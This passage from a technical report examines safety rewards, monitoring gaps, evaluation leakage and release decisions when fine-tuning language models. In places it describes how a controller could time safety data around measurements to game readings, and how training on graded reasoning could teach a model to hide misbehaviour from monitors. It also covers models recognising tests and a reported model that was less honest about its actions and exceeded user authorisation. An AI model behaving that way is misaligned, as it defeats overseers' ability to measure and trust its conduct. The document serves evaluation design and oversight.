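A similar problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that several algorithms implicitly give a reward of zero after an episode ends. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the rewards before the end are positive, and by finishing quickly if they are negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), a standard algorithm with negative rewards failed to learn its task when an episode could end in several ways.

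*DERAIL* (2020) checks for a bias towards stopping with two versions of a simple environment in which the agent can either continue or end the episode early. The reward at every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with this bias does badly in the first and well in the second, so a developer who ran only one version might miss the bias.

A replay controller could have this problem if the training program abandons runs that become unstable. With a penalty of 0.2 per decision, a complete run of 24 decisions loses 4.8, while a run that breaks down after six loses only 1.2. The other parts of the reward might outweigh this difference, but it would be better to give an abandoned run the worst score for every decision it missed.

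### Monitored Markov decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally describes problems where rewards can be missing. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next situation, or state, depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward.

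The environment produces a reward $r^E_t$ at every step. Instead of this reward, the agent receives

$$\hat r^E_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^E_t,\, s^M_t,\, a^M_t).$$

Here $s^M_t$ is the monitor's state, for example whether a judge is running, and $a^M_t$ is an action that affects the monitor, such as requesting a measurement. The result can be a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means "not observed" and is different from zero. The monitor also has its own reward $r^M_t$, which can represent the cost of measuring. With a discount $d$, the agent's goal is to maximise

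$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d^{\,t-1}\,(r^E_t + r^M_t).$$

This sum includes the true reward even when the agent does not observe it. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is undesirable even though nobody is there to object. Similarly, a data mixture can weaken refusals even when the judge is not running.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways of handling missing rewards. They simulated a robot that looks after eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for watering the floor. The robot sees these rewards only when it asks for monitoring, which loses it another 0.2 each time. Ideally, it would ask while learning and then stop, since watering a dry plant earns the same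 reward whether or not the robot sees that reward.

When missing rewards counted as zero, the robot learned to ask for monitoring all the time. When the program left out every step without an observed reward, the robot asked only when watering. In the third version, the program trained a reward model, a network that predicts the reward from the situation and the action, and used its predictions throughout. This robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible behaviour.

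The zero rule explains only part of the first result. Watering a dry plant with monitoring earns 0.8 after the fee, compared with a recorded zero without it, so the robot should request monitoring when watering. But requesting it while walking incurs the 0.2 fee and gains nothing. Perhaps the network learned this distinction badly, or the results for the first two methods were swapped. In either case, both robots kept requesting monitoring that they no longer needed.

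### Filling the gaps between measurements

The simplest way to fill a gap is to repeat the last reading. If $S$ was 0.80 at step 200, the program also uses 0.80 at steps 250, 300 and 350. On a fixed schedule this does little harm, because the safety reward at those steps is the same whichever mixture the controller chooses. However, it delays feedback. If the mixture chosen at step 200 weakens refusals, the drop in $S$ first appears at step 400, combined with the effects of three later choices, so PPO needs more runs to isolate the effect of each choice.

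Repeating the last reading is riskier if the controller can influence when measurements happen. After a score of 0.85, it would keep receiving 0.85 as long as it avoided another measurement, even if the true score dropped to 0.70.

The program could instead estimate the missing scores, as in the most successful version of the plant experiment. It might predict $S$ from the validation losses and the probability of common refusal openings, after learning the relationship from steps where $S$ was also measured. An estimate would respond to a bad mixture immediately, but it can't detect a change in behaviour that doesn't affect those measurements.

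Mohammedalamen and Bowling also show how estimates can fail in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, and it correctly applied what it learned there to the plants on the right. The researchers then added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a 1-point penalty, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though its input encoded them differently. A safety estimate learned during the code stage could fail in the same way during creative writing, if the model began to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction.

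To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different starting points. At each update, the program drew ten of these at random and improved the robot's behaviour according to the most pessimistic one. The robot then watered one unfamiliar type of plant 0.75 times per episode, down from 4.0, and watered familiar plants as often as before. Pessimism probably accounts for less than half of this reduction, because averaging the ten models already lowered the figure to 1.2. The starting figure of 4.0 is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 8.0.

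*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that assumes the worst possible value for rewards that can never be observed. Given a choice between a path to gold and a path to an unknown outcome, which might be a treasure chest or a snake, the agent takes the gold. A separate part of the algorithm first makes the agent try to observe every reward, because an agent that assumed the worst from the start might never look for rewards that are merely hard to observe.

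The worst possible $S$ is $-\gamma$, the score of a model that answers every harmful request and refuses every harmless one. Assuming this value when the signal is missing would probably make a replay controller avoid unfamiliar mixtures, including good ones. A developer can measure safety behaviour at any checkpoint, so it makes more sense to measure it when a new kind of stage begins.

Leaving the safety term out of the reward when there is no measurement avoids inventing a value. However, PPO compares the actual reward with a baseline, the expected reward, which then has to account for whether safety was measured. Suppose the safety term $\beta S$ is 0.40 at every fourth decision and absent at the others. A baseline that doesn't account for this includes the average, 0.10, at every decision. Every measured decision then looks 0.30 better than expected and every unmeasured one 0.10 worse,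 whatever mixture the controller chose.

The program can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for the safety term, using only the decisions for which safety was measured. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a safety reading of 0.84 when the average is 0.80 adds 0.02 to the controller's result. A missing reading does not change the result.

Leaving out the safety term when there is no reading also lowers its average weight. If only a quarter of decisions have a reading, a $\beta$ of 0.5 has the same average weight as a $\beta$ of 0.125 applied to every decision. That is below the 0.3 that $\beta$ had to exceed for the safer mixture to receive the higher reward in the earlier example. Multiplying $\beta$ by four restores the average weight, but also multiplies the effect of each reading's random error by four.

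It's safest not to let the controller decide when to take measurements, because it may not request them when they are most useful. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of this failure. An agent in a corridor can walk to a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it can see what a coin is worth only after taking a penalty to press a button.

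Many exploration methods start with a high estimate for every option and lower it when the reward is less than expected. If the agent collects a coin without pressing the button, it learns nothing about the coin's value, so its estimates for both coins stay high. Pressing the button carries a known penalty, so the agent keeps collecting the nearer coin and never discovers that the other is worth more. A controller that was penalised for requesting safety readings could keep using a poor mixture for the same reason.

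A fixed schedule prevents this, but the controller could learn to replay safety data just before each reading and neglect it in between. One interval is long enough to repair the lost safety performance. With a batch size of 32 and a safety share of 20 per cent, 50 steps use about 320 safety examples, and Ung and colleagues nearly restored safety performance with about 113. Measuring at random steps makes this strategy unreliable. The program should still take a reading at the end of every stage, when the developer might release the model.

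A replay controller may do better with a safety signal at every decision. Judging answers to 50 harmful prompts each time takes no more work than judging 200 at every fourth decision. At a refusal rate of 80 per cent, the smaller sample raises the standard error of each reading from 2.8 to 5.7 points, but PPO averages over many decisions. The noise affects only the reward, because ProxyMix doesn't include $S$ in the controller's input. The developer can use different prompts each time, as long as every group covers the same kinds of harm.

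### Rescaling rewards when only some include a safety score

Shihab and colleagues rescale the controller's rewards, which usually means subtracting their average over the recorded decisions and dividing by their standard deviation. If only some decisions include a safety score, this can hide the differences between good and bad mixtures.

Suppose safety is measured for six of a run's 24 decisions and adds 0.40 to the reward for each. The rest of the reward averages 0.10 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined reward then averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.18. After rescaling, a typical measured decision scores 1.7 and a typical unmeasured one scores −0.6. A difference of 0.05 between two mixtures now counts as only 0.28 standard deviations, whereas it would have counted as one if safety had added the same amount to every decision's reward.

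If the controller can't influence when safety is measured, the jumps in reward between measured and unmeasured decisions don't favour any particular mixture, but they still add noise, which slows learning. The network that supplies PPO's baseline can learn to predict some of these jumps, such as the one when a safety score first appears at the start of the third stage. But that doesn't restore the size of the other differences in reward, because the program has already divided them by the larger standard deviation.

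The program can fix both problems by centring the safety score before adding it to the reward. It subtracts the average of the measured scores over many runs, divides by a fixed number, and uses zero where a score is missing. Zero then represents an average score, so it neither rewards nor penalises a missing one. The training records should mark missing scores with a separate symbol, because a filled-in zero would otherwise look the same as a measured one.

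### Safety rewards for some examples only

Some examples have no safety score, so the program has nothing to estimate or carry forward for them. Refusal accuracy, for instance, applies only to harmful prompts. A model that refuses 160 of 200 harmful prompts has a refusal accuracy of 80 per cent. If the program also counted 200 harmless prompts that the model answered as failures to refuse, it would report 40 per cent.

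Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SafeSearch* when they trained search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and use the results in their answers. Training such an agent only to answer factual questions made it less safe. On 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14.3 per cent of the time without search, 27.3 per cent as a search agent, and 36.3 per cent as a search agent trained on factual questions.

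They therefore mixed 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 harmful instructions and chose the reward according to the source of each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{answer}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a factual question,} \\ r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful instruction.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is what the agent writes, including its search queries. The agent therefore gets no safety reward on factual questions. This is harmless here because the agent can't change which dataset a prompt came from. If a program decided whether to apply the safety reward by looking at the answer, the agent could influence that decision by changing what it writes.

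A correct answer to a factual question earns 1. For a harmful instruction, an unsafe answer loses 0.75, while a safe one earns between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much acceptable help it offers, such as legal background or a safer alternative. The agent also gains a little for each safe search query and loses a little for each unsafe one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO:

| Agent | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildTeaming | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct answers, HotpotQA |
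|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Factual questions only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| SafeSearch | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 5.8% | 3.6% | 54.7% | 37.7% |

SafeSearch removed nearly all the harmful answers with no measurable loss on factual questions. The StrongREJECT result is more convincing because the harmful training instructions came from WildTeaming, a collection of prompts designed to get around refusals. Simpler protections were much less effective. Blocking unsafe queries in the agent trained only on factual questions left 31.1 per cent of StrongREJECT answers harmful, and removing unsafe documents from the search results left 35.2 per cent harmful.

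The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 63.5 to 15.0 per cent on StrongREJECT and from 88.6 to 48.9 per cent on WildTeaming. The model gpt-oss-20b both supplied the safety reward and judged the test answers. Some of the improvement might therefore be specific to this judge, and scoring the answers with a second judge would help to measure how much.

The effect of the query reward depends on what the agent gets for not searching and what else it can gain by searching. Before scaling, the agent gains 1 if the judge considers its first query safe and loses 3.5 if not, while an agent that doesn't search gets zero. Considering this term alone, a search is worthwhile only if the judge is at least 78 per cent likely to approve it. Adding the query reward reduced searches from 27.9 to 4.9 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts. But when the reward for a safe answer no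 longer depended on how helpful it was, adding the query reward increased searches from 1.4 to 19.9 per cent.

The query reward had a surprisingly large effect on safety for its size. After scaling, a safe first query earns 0.005 and an unsafe one loses 0.0175, while a safe and very helpful answer earns 2. Zhan and colleagues report averages over three runs, but don't specify whether they trained each agent three times or tested one trained agent three times. If they trained each agent only once, part of the difference could be due to chance.

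Choosing the reward by dataset also affects the balance between the two rewards. PPO's baseline can depend on the prompt, so it can learn to predict different rewards for a factual question and a harmful instruction. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares a safety reward with a factual one. Zhan and colleagues scaled the safety reward by 0.1 in their GRPO runs. If the program divides by the spread of rewards for each prompt, as standard GRPO does, this scale cancels out, and the balance depends much more on the share of harmful instructions in the training data. The GRPO version of SafeSearch did about as well as the PPO version, with 0.5 per cent harmful answers on StrongREJECT and 40.1 per cent correct answers on HotpotQA.

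Neither dataset contains harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, so nothing in the training directly discourages the agent from refusing a question such as how to kill a Python process, and the tests wouldn't reveal such refusals. Rewarding helpful safe answers discourages blanket refusals of harmful instructions, but it doesn't teach the agent to recognise harmless instructions. A developer could add a third group of prompts, which look harmful but aren't, and reward the agent for answering them properly.

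## Checking the result with safety tests the reward never used

A model may score well on the prompts used in its reward because it handles harmful requests well, or because training has adapted it to those particular prompts and their judge. Scoring the same prompts again can't show which. When a test influences training, which is called evaluation leakage, later scores on that test are too favourable. To rule this out, a developer needs a held-out safety test, meaning one whose results have never affected training, the reward or the choice between checkpoints.

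Suppose a replay controller trains over 200 complete runs, each with four stages of 1,000 gradient steps. If the program measures safety on the same 200 harmful prompts every 50 steps, it takes 80 measurements per run and 16,000 in total. Information about those prompts can leak into the controller even if none of them appears in the language model's training data, because PPO reinforces whichever mixtures raised the score on them.

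### How reuse makes a score too favourable

The simplest kind of leakage comes from picking the best of several scores. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 80 per cent. If each is tested on 200 prompts, the highest measured rate will typically be about 85 per cent through sampling noise alone. With 16,000 such checkpoints and independent errors, it would be about 90 per cent.

The error can grow faster when later choices build on earlier scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to the training data, none of which affects the model's safety. Each one alters the answers to four of the 200 prompts, and each altered answer is as likely to become a refusal as to stop being one. The best single change will usually appear to raise the score by 2 points. If the developer combines every change that raised the score, and their effects add up, the apparent gain is 7 or 8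 points.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for any holdout set, meaning data set aside to check results. It gives tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training as common examples of reuse in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

One of their bounds depends on how much information the earlier answers contain. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the holdout set gives a misleading result for a question chosen in advance. If the earlier answers fit into $k$ bits, they can take at most $2^k$ forms, and each form might lead the analyst to a different next question. The chance of a misleading result is then at most $2^k\beta$.

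For $n$ independent prompts, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Combining the two gives a limit on the error that holds with 95 per cent confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}.$$

A count of refusals among 200 prompts has 201 possible values, so each reading contains up to 7.7 bits, while a pass-or-fail result contains one. The table gives the resulting limits in percentage points. Its second column covers all the readings together if the developer chose every model in advance.

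| Readings | Models chosen in advance | Next model depends on passes and fails | Next model depends on exact counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 38 |
| 80 | 14 | 38 | No limit |
| 16,000 | 18 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100 points. With exact counts, that happens after 75 readings, before the controller completes its first run.

Real benchmarks usually show far less overfitting than these worst-case bounds allow. Dwork and colleagues mention the ImageNet image-recognition competition as a case of heavy adaptive reuse. When researchers later collected new images by a similar procedure, models scored lower on them, but their ranking hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring for a safety reward, because the ImageNet competitors were mostly trying to build better classifiers, whereas PPO adjusts the controller directly to raise the score.

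### A holdout set that can answer many questions

Dwork and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set safely. It works by revealing very little about that set. A developer could apply it to refusals by keeping working prompts, which supply the reward, apart from holdout prompts, which only the program can access. For each checkpoint, it would then work as follows:

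1. The program measures the refusal rate on both sets of prompts.
2. It adds random noise to a threshold set in advance, and compares the gap between the two rates with the result.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the rate on the working prompts. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the rate on the holdout prompts plus some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
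5. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 5 points, a checkpoint that refuses 88 per cent of the working prompts and 86 per cent of the holdout prompts would normally get the answer 88. If a later one refuses 95 and 84 per cent, the program might return 85, and the developer would know that the reward had begun to overfit. (The paper's introduction describes the noisy number as the average on the training set, but only the holdout average would correct the analyst's mistake.)

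The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any single record can affect a published result. If no single prompt has much effect on the answers, the developer can't gradually learn which prompts the holdout set contains and fit the model to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the developer doesn't overfit too often.

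A few hundred prompts are probably too few for this. One prompt changes the average by 0.5 points in a set of 200, but by only 0.05 points in a set of 2,000. Noise large enough to hide a 0.5-point change would also hide many of the changes a developer wants to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent, and four paraphrases of one request are not independent.

Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy on the holdout set is above a given level. It relies on most answers being the same. Suppose a developer makes up to 100 checks and stops after the second failure. Only 5,051 patterns of passes and failures are possible, so the record contains about 12 bits, compared with 100 if any pattern were possible. With 2,000 prompts, this lowers the limit on the error from 13.5 to 5.5 percentage points. With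 200 prompts, the limit is still about 17 points.

For a replay controller, a developer could check the holdout prompts once at the end of each training run. This would take 200 checks instead of 16,000, and the developer would detect overfitting soon enough to change the reward.

### How far a replay controller can fit its test

A controller has less opportunity to overfit than a language model trained on the same score. Suppose a developer uses the readings only to choose one fixed mixture for the mathematics stage. There are 6,545 ways to divide the 32 places in a batch among four datasets. If each mixture always produced the same model, the limit on the error would be about 18 points with 200 prompts, no matter how often the developer read the score. This kind of counting gives no useful limit for a LoRA adapter, because it has millions of adjustable numbers.

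ProxyMix chooses a new mixture every 50 steps, so it has far more options than this, and counting them soon stops giving a useful limit too. A better argument is that replay shares affect whole groups of prompts at once. More safety data may make the model refuse more requests for phishing emails. Gradient steps on one particular phishing prompt could quite easily teach the model to refuse that prompt and comply with all the similar ones, but no set of four proportions can do this.

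Moving the controller to a larger model also removes some of the leakage, because the small model's lucky scores in individual runs mostly won't recur. But if the validation set contains too few role-play prompts, or its judge mistakes apologetic answers for refusals, the controller will have learned to favour mixtures that score well because of those flaws, and the large model will train on similar mixtures. A held-out test with the same flaws wouldn't reveal this.

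### Rejecting failures or training on the test

A developer can use a safety test to reject models that fail it, or add the test result to the reward so that training produces models that pass. A simple calculation shows how different these two uses can be.

Suppose 10 per cent of a laboratory's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning here one that behaves well outside the test too. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The odds that a model is aligned, given that it passed, are

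$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass. If the laboratory rejects every model that fails and tries another idea, the model it finally accepts has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

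Now suppose that every misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a small change to its weights. If the laboratory trains on the test, gradient descent may make that change and leave everything else as it was. All the models then pass, so passing gives no information about alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned may stay at 10 per cent.

The 50 per cent figure depends on the test being fairly good and on ideas succeeding or failing independently. If 1 per cent of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, rejecting failures raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2 per cent. Ideas from the same laboratory also tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all work and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A model that passes after one earlier failure then has a 10 per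 cent chance of being aligned, not 50, and one that passes after five failures is almost certainly misaligned. A pass obtained by rerunning the same fine-tuning procedure with new random seeds is therefore much weaker evidence of alignment than a pass at the first attempt.

The case against training on the test is incomplete too, because such training can also increase the share of models that are aligned. If it raised that share from 10 to 60 per cent, the laboratory would do better than by rejecting models that fail the test, even if every misaligned model now passed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support for this. The company built new tests from failures it had seen in internal use, and reports that improving its model on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. It gives no figures for the size of the effect.

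Training repeatedly until a model passes can also be expensive. In the example, only 18 per cent of models pass, so the laboratory would need between five and six training runs on average to get one. That is affordable for a LoRA adapter but not for the largest models. With a good test, it is cheaper to try the training procedures on small runs first and rule out the failures before the expensive run.

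Whether to train on a signal therefore depends on how easily the model can satisfy it without becoming safer. Training a model to refuse straightforward harmful requests probably carries over to other requests, but training it to deny having hidden aims may teach it only to give that answer. A replay controller is an intermediate case, because it trains on the safety score but can't make arbitrary small changes to the model's weights. The assumption behind the 10 per cent figure therefore fits it poorly, although nobody has measured how much better the controller does.

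### Splitting the prompts

A developer who wants to use some safety signals in training and reserve others for testing has to separate them before training starts. Three sets of prompts are enough: a validation set for the reward, a smaller set for checks after each stage, and a final test set that the developer doesn't use until a model is ready for release.

Each base request should be grouped with all its variants. Suppose the developer has 50 harmful requests, each in direct, indirect, role-play and multi-turn form, and assigns each of the 200 prompts at random to one of two halves. On average, about 44 of the 50 requests will have versions in both halves. A model that has learned to refuse a direct request for a phishing email will probably refuse the role-play version too, so the final test will overestimate how well it handles new requests.

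The final test should include some datasets that contributed nothing to the reward or the replay data, because prompts from one dataset often share a style and the same few authors. The developer should also search the replay data for close matches with test prompts, since public datasets of safety prompts sometimes include prompts from one another.

The final test needs a different judge from the one used in training. Fang and colleagues did not take this precaution when they tested GR-SAP. The second judge could be a model from a different developer. People could then check about a hundred answers on which the two judges disagree and a hundred on which they agree.

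Some kinds of attack and some languages should appear only in the final test. For example, the reward could cover direct requests, indirect requests and role-play in English, while the final test adds multi-turn conversations and requests in Polish and Swahili. The safety-tuned model has to be given this test before fine-tuning begins, because the new kinds of prompt may be harder to start with. If its refusal rate then rises from 90 to 91 per cent on the familiar kinds of harmful prompt but falls from 84 to 75 per cent on the new ones, training has improved the behaviour the reward measured while other safety behaviour got worse. Harmless prompts need the same treatment, with some topics and languages kept out of the reward.

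Testing after every stage shows where a loss of safety began, unlike a single test at the end. If developers see only a pass or a fail each time, they learn little about the test prompts. Four such results raise the 95 per cent error limit for a set of 1,000 prompts from 4.3 to 5.7 percentage points. Developers learn far more if they read the failed answers and write replay examples to fix them, so those prompts belong in the validation set from then on.

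A developer should report refusals and over-refusal separately, each with a confidence interval. If the developer makes a claim about the training method, and not just about one model, they should also report the results for every random seed.

### A release decision

Before opening the final test, the developer has to decide how large a fall in the score would lead them to reject the model, because after months of work it is tempting to accept a 6-point loss. One way to choose the limit is to estimate its consequences. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month that resemble the test prompts, a 5-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate means the model fails to refuse 500 more of them each month.

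Suppose the developer decides that refusals may fall by no more than 5 points and over-refusal may rise by no more than 4, compared with the safety-tuned starting model. The whole 95 per cent interval has to stay within the limit, and familiar and new kinds of attack have to pass separately. All the prompts come from different base requests. After the mathematics stage, the results are as follows:

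| Test | Prompts | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, familiar attacks | 600 | 92.0% | 91.0% | −1.0 (−3.0 to +1.0) |
| Refusals, new attacks and languages | 400 | 85.0% | 77.0% | −8.0 (−11.6 to −4.4) |
| Over-refusal | 600 | 5.0% | 6.5% | +1.5 (0.0 to +3.0) |

The intervals use paired answers. On the new attacks, for example, the model stopped refusing 44 prompts and started refusing 12. The net loss is 32 out of 400, or 8 points, with a standard error of

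$$\frac{\sqrt{44+12-32^2/400}}{400} = 0.018.$$

The developer rejects the model because it handles the new attacks clearly worse than before, even though its results on the familiar attacks and the harmless prompts are well within their limits. A developer who checked only the combined result for all 1,000 harmful prompts would have seen a fall of 3.8 points, which is within the 5-point limit, and would have released the model.

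If the model passes its safety checks after the code stage but fails them after the writing stage, the developer can return to the checkpoint saved after the code stage and retrain the later stages with more varied safety data. Because the test result has now influenced training, the retrained model's final test will need some new prompts, and a pass will be weaker evidence of safety than it would have been on the first attempt.

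A strict rule will sometimes reject a good model. With 400 prompts and this many changed answers, a model whose true refusal rate had not fallen would fail this test about one time in four. With 1,600 prompts, it would almost never fail. If failing would be expensive, the developer should write more prompts before training starts, because relaxing the limit afterwards would defeat its purpose.

### What developers say they do

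Most published accounts of current practice come from the largest laboratories and concern their most capable models, known as frontier models. These accounts seldom describe how the laboratories divide prompts between rewards and tests, but several of the laboratories' rules serve the same purpose as that division.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

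The guidelines also restrict what automated graders, the models that score answers during training, can read. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reward depended on that reasoning, training could teach a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of it while continuing to misbehave. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward lets evaluators use it as independent evidence, like the results of a held-out test.

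Developers can easily break this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside research group Redwood Research, examines an OpenAI report on training runs in which some graders had access to the model's chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Developers can expect similar mistakes with safety prompts, and should record which program has read which set of prompts.

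The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which they stop. Holding prompts back doesn't solve this problem, since a model could behave well on prompts it has never encountered simply because they look like a test. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published later, in December 2026, discusses the same problem where it covers fixed tests. It describes combining those tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

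The company's existing tests missed failures in the long-running model. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that a laboratory has to be able to pause a model or return to an earlier version. A smaller company could do the same by first releasing a fine-tuned model to a few users and keeping the previous checkpoint ready.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. It names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts from a Wall Street Journal interview that this model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more often went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI therefore rejected it because it was worse than an earlier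 model, as in the release decision above, although the account gives no numerical limit. The company hopes to train the same base model further. If its engineers use the failed tests to design that training, they will need new tests to judge the result.

Outside assessors can supply tests that a developer has never trained on. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to checkpoints and to training and evaluation data, which would let them check whether the training data overlaps with the evaluation data. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not reward models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi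 welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

For other developers, the available evidence is more general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and describes evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A company could follow such a schedule exactly and still use the test prompts in its reward. Anyone judging a claim that training preserved a model's safety should therefore ask which prompts and judges the reward used, and whether the final test shared any of them.
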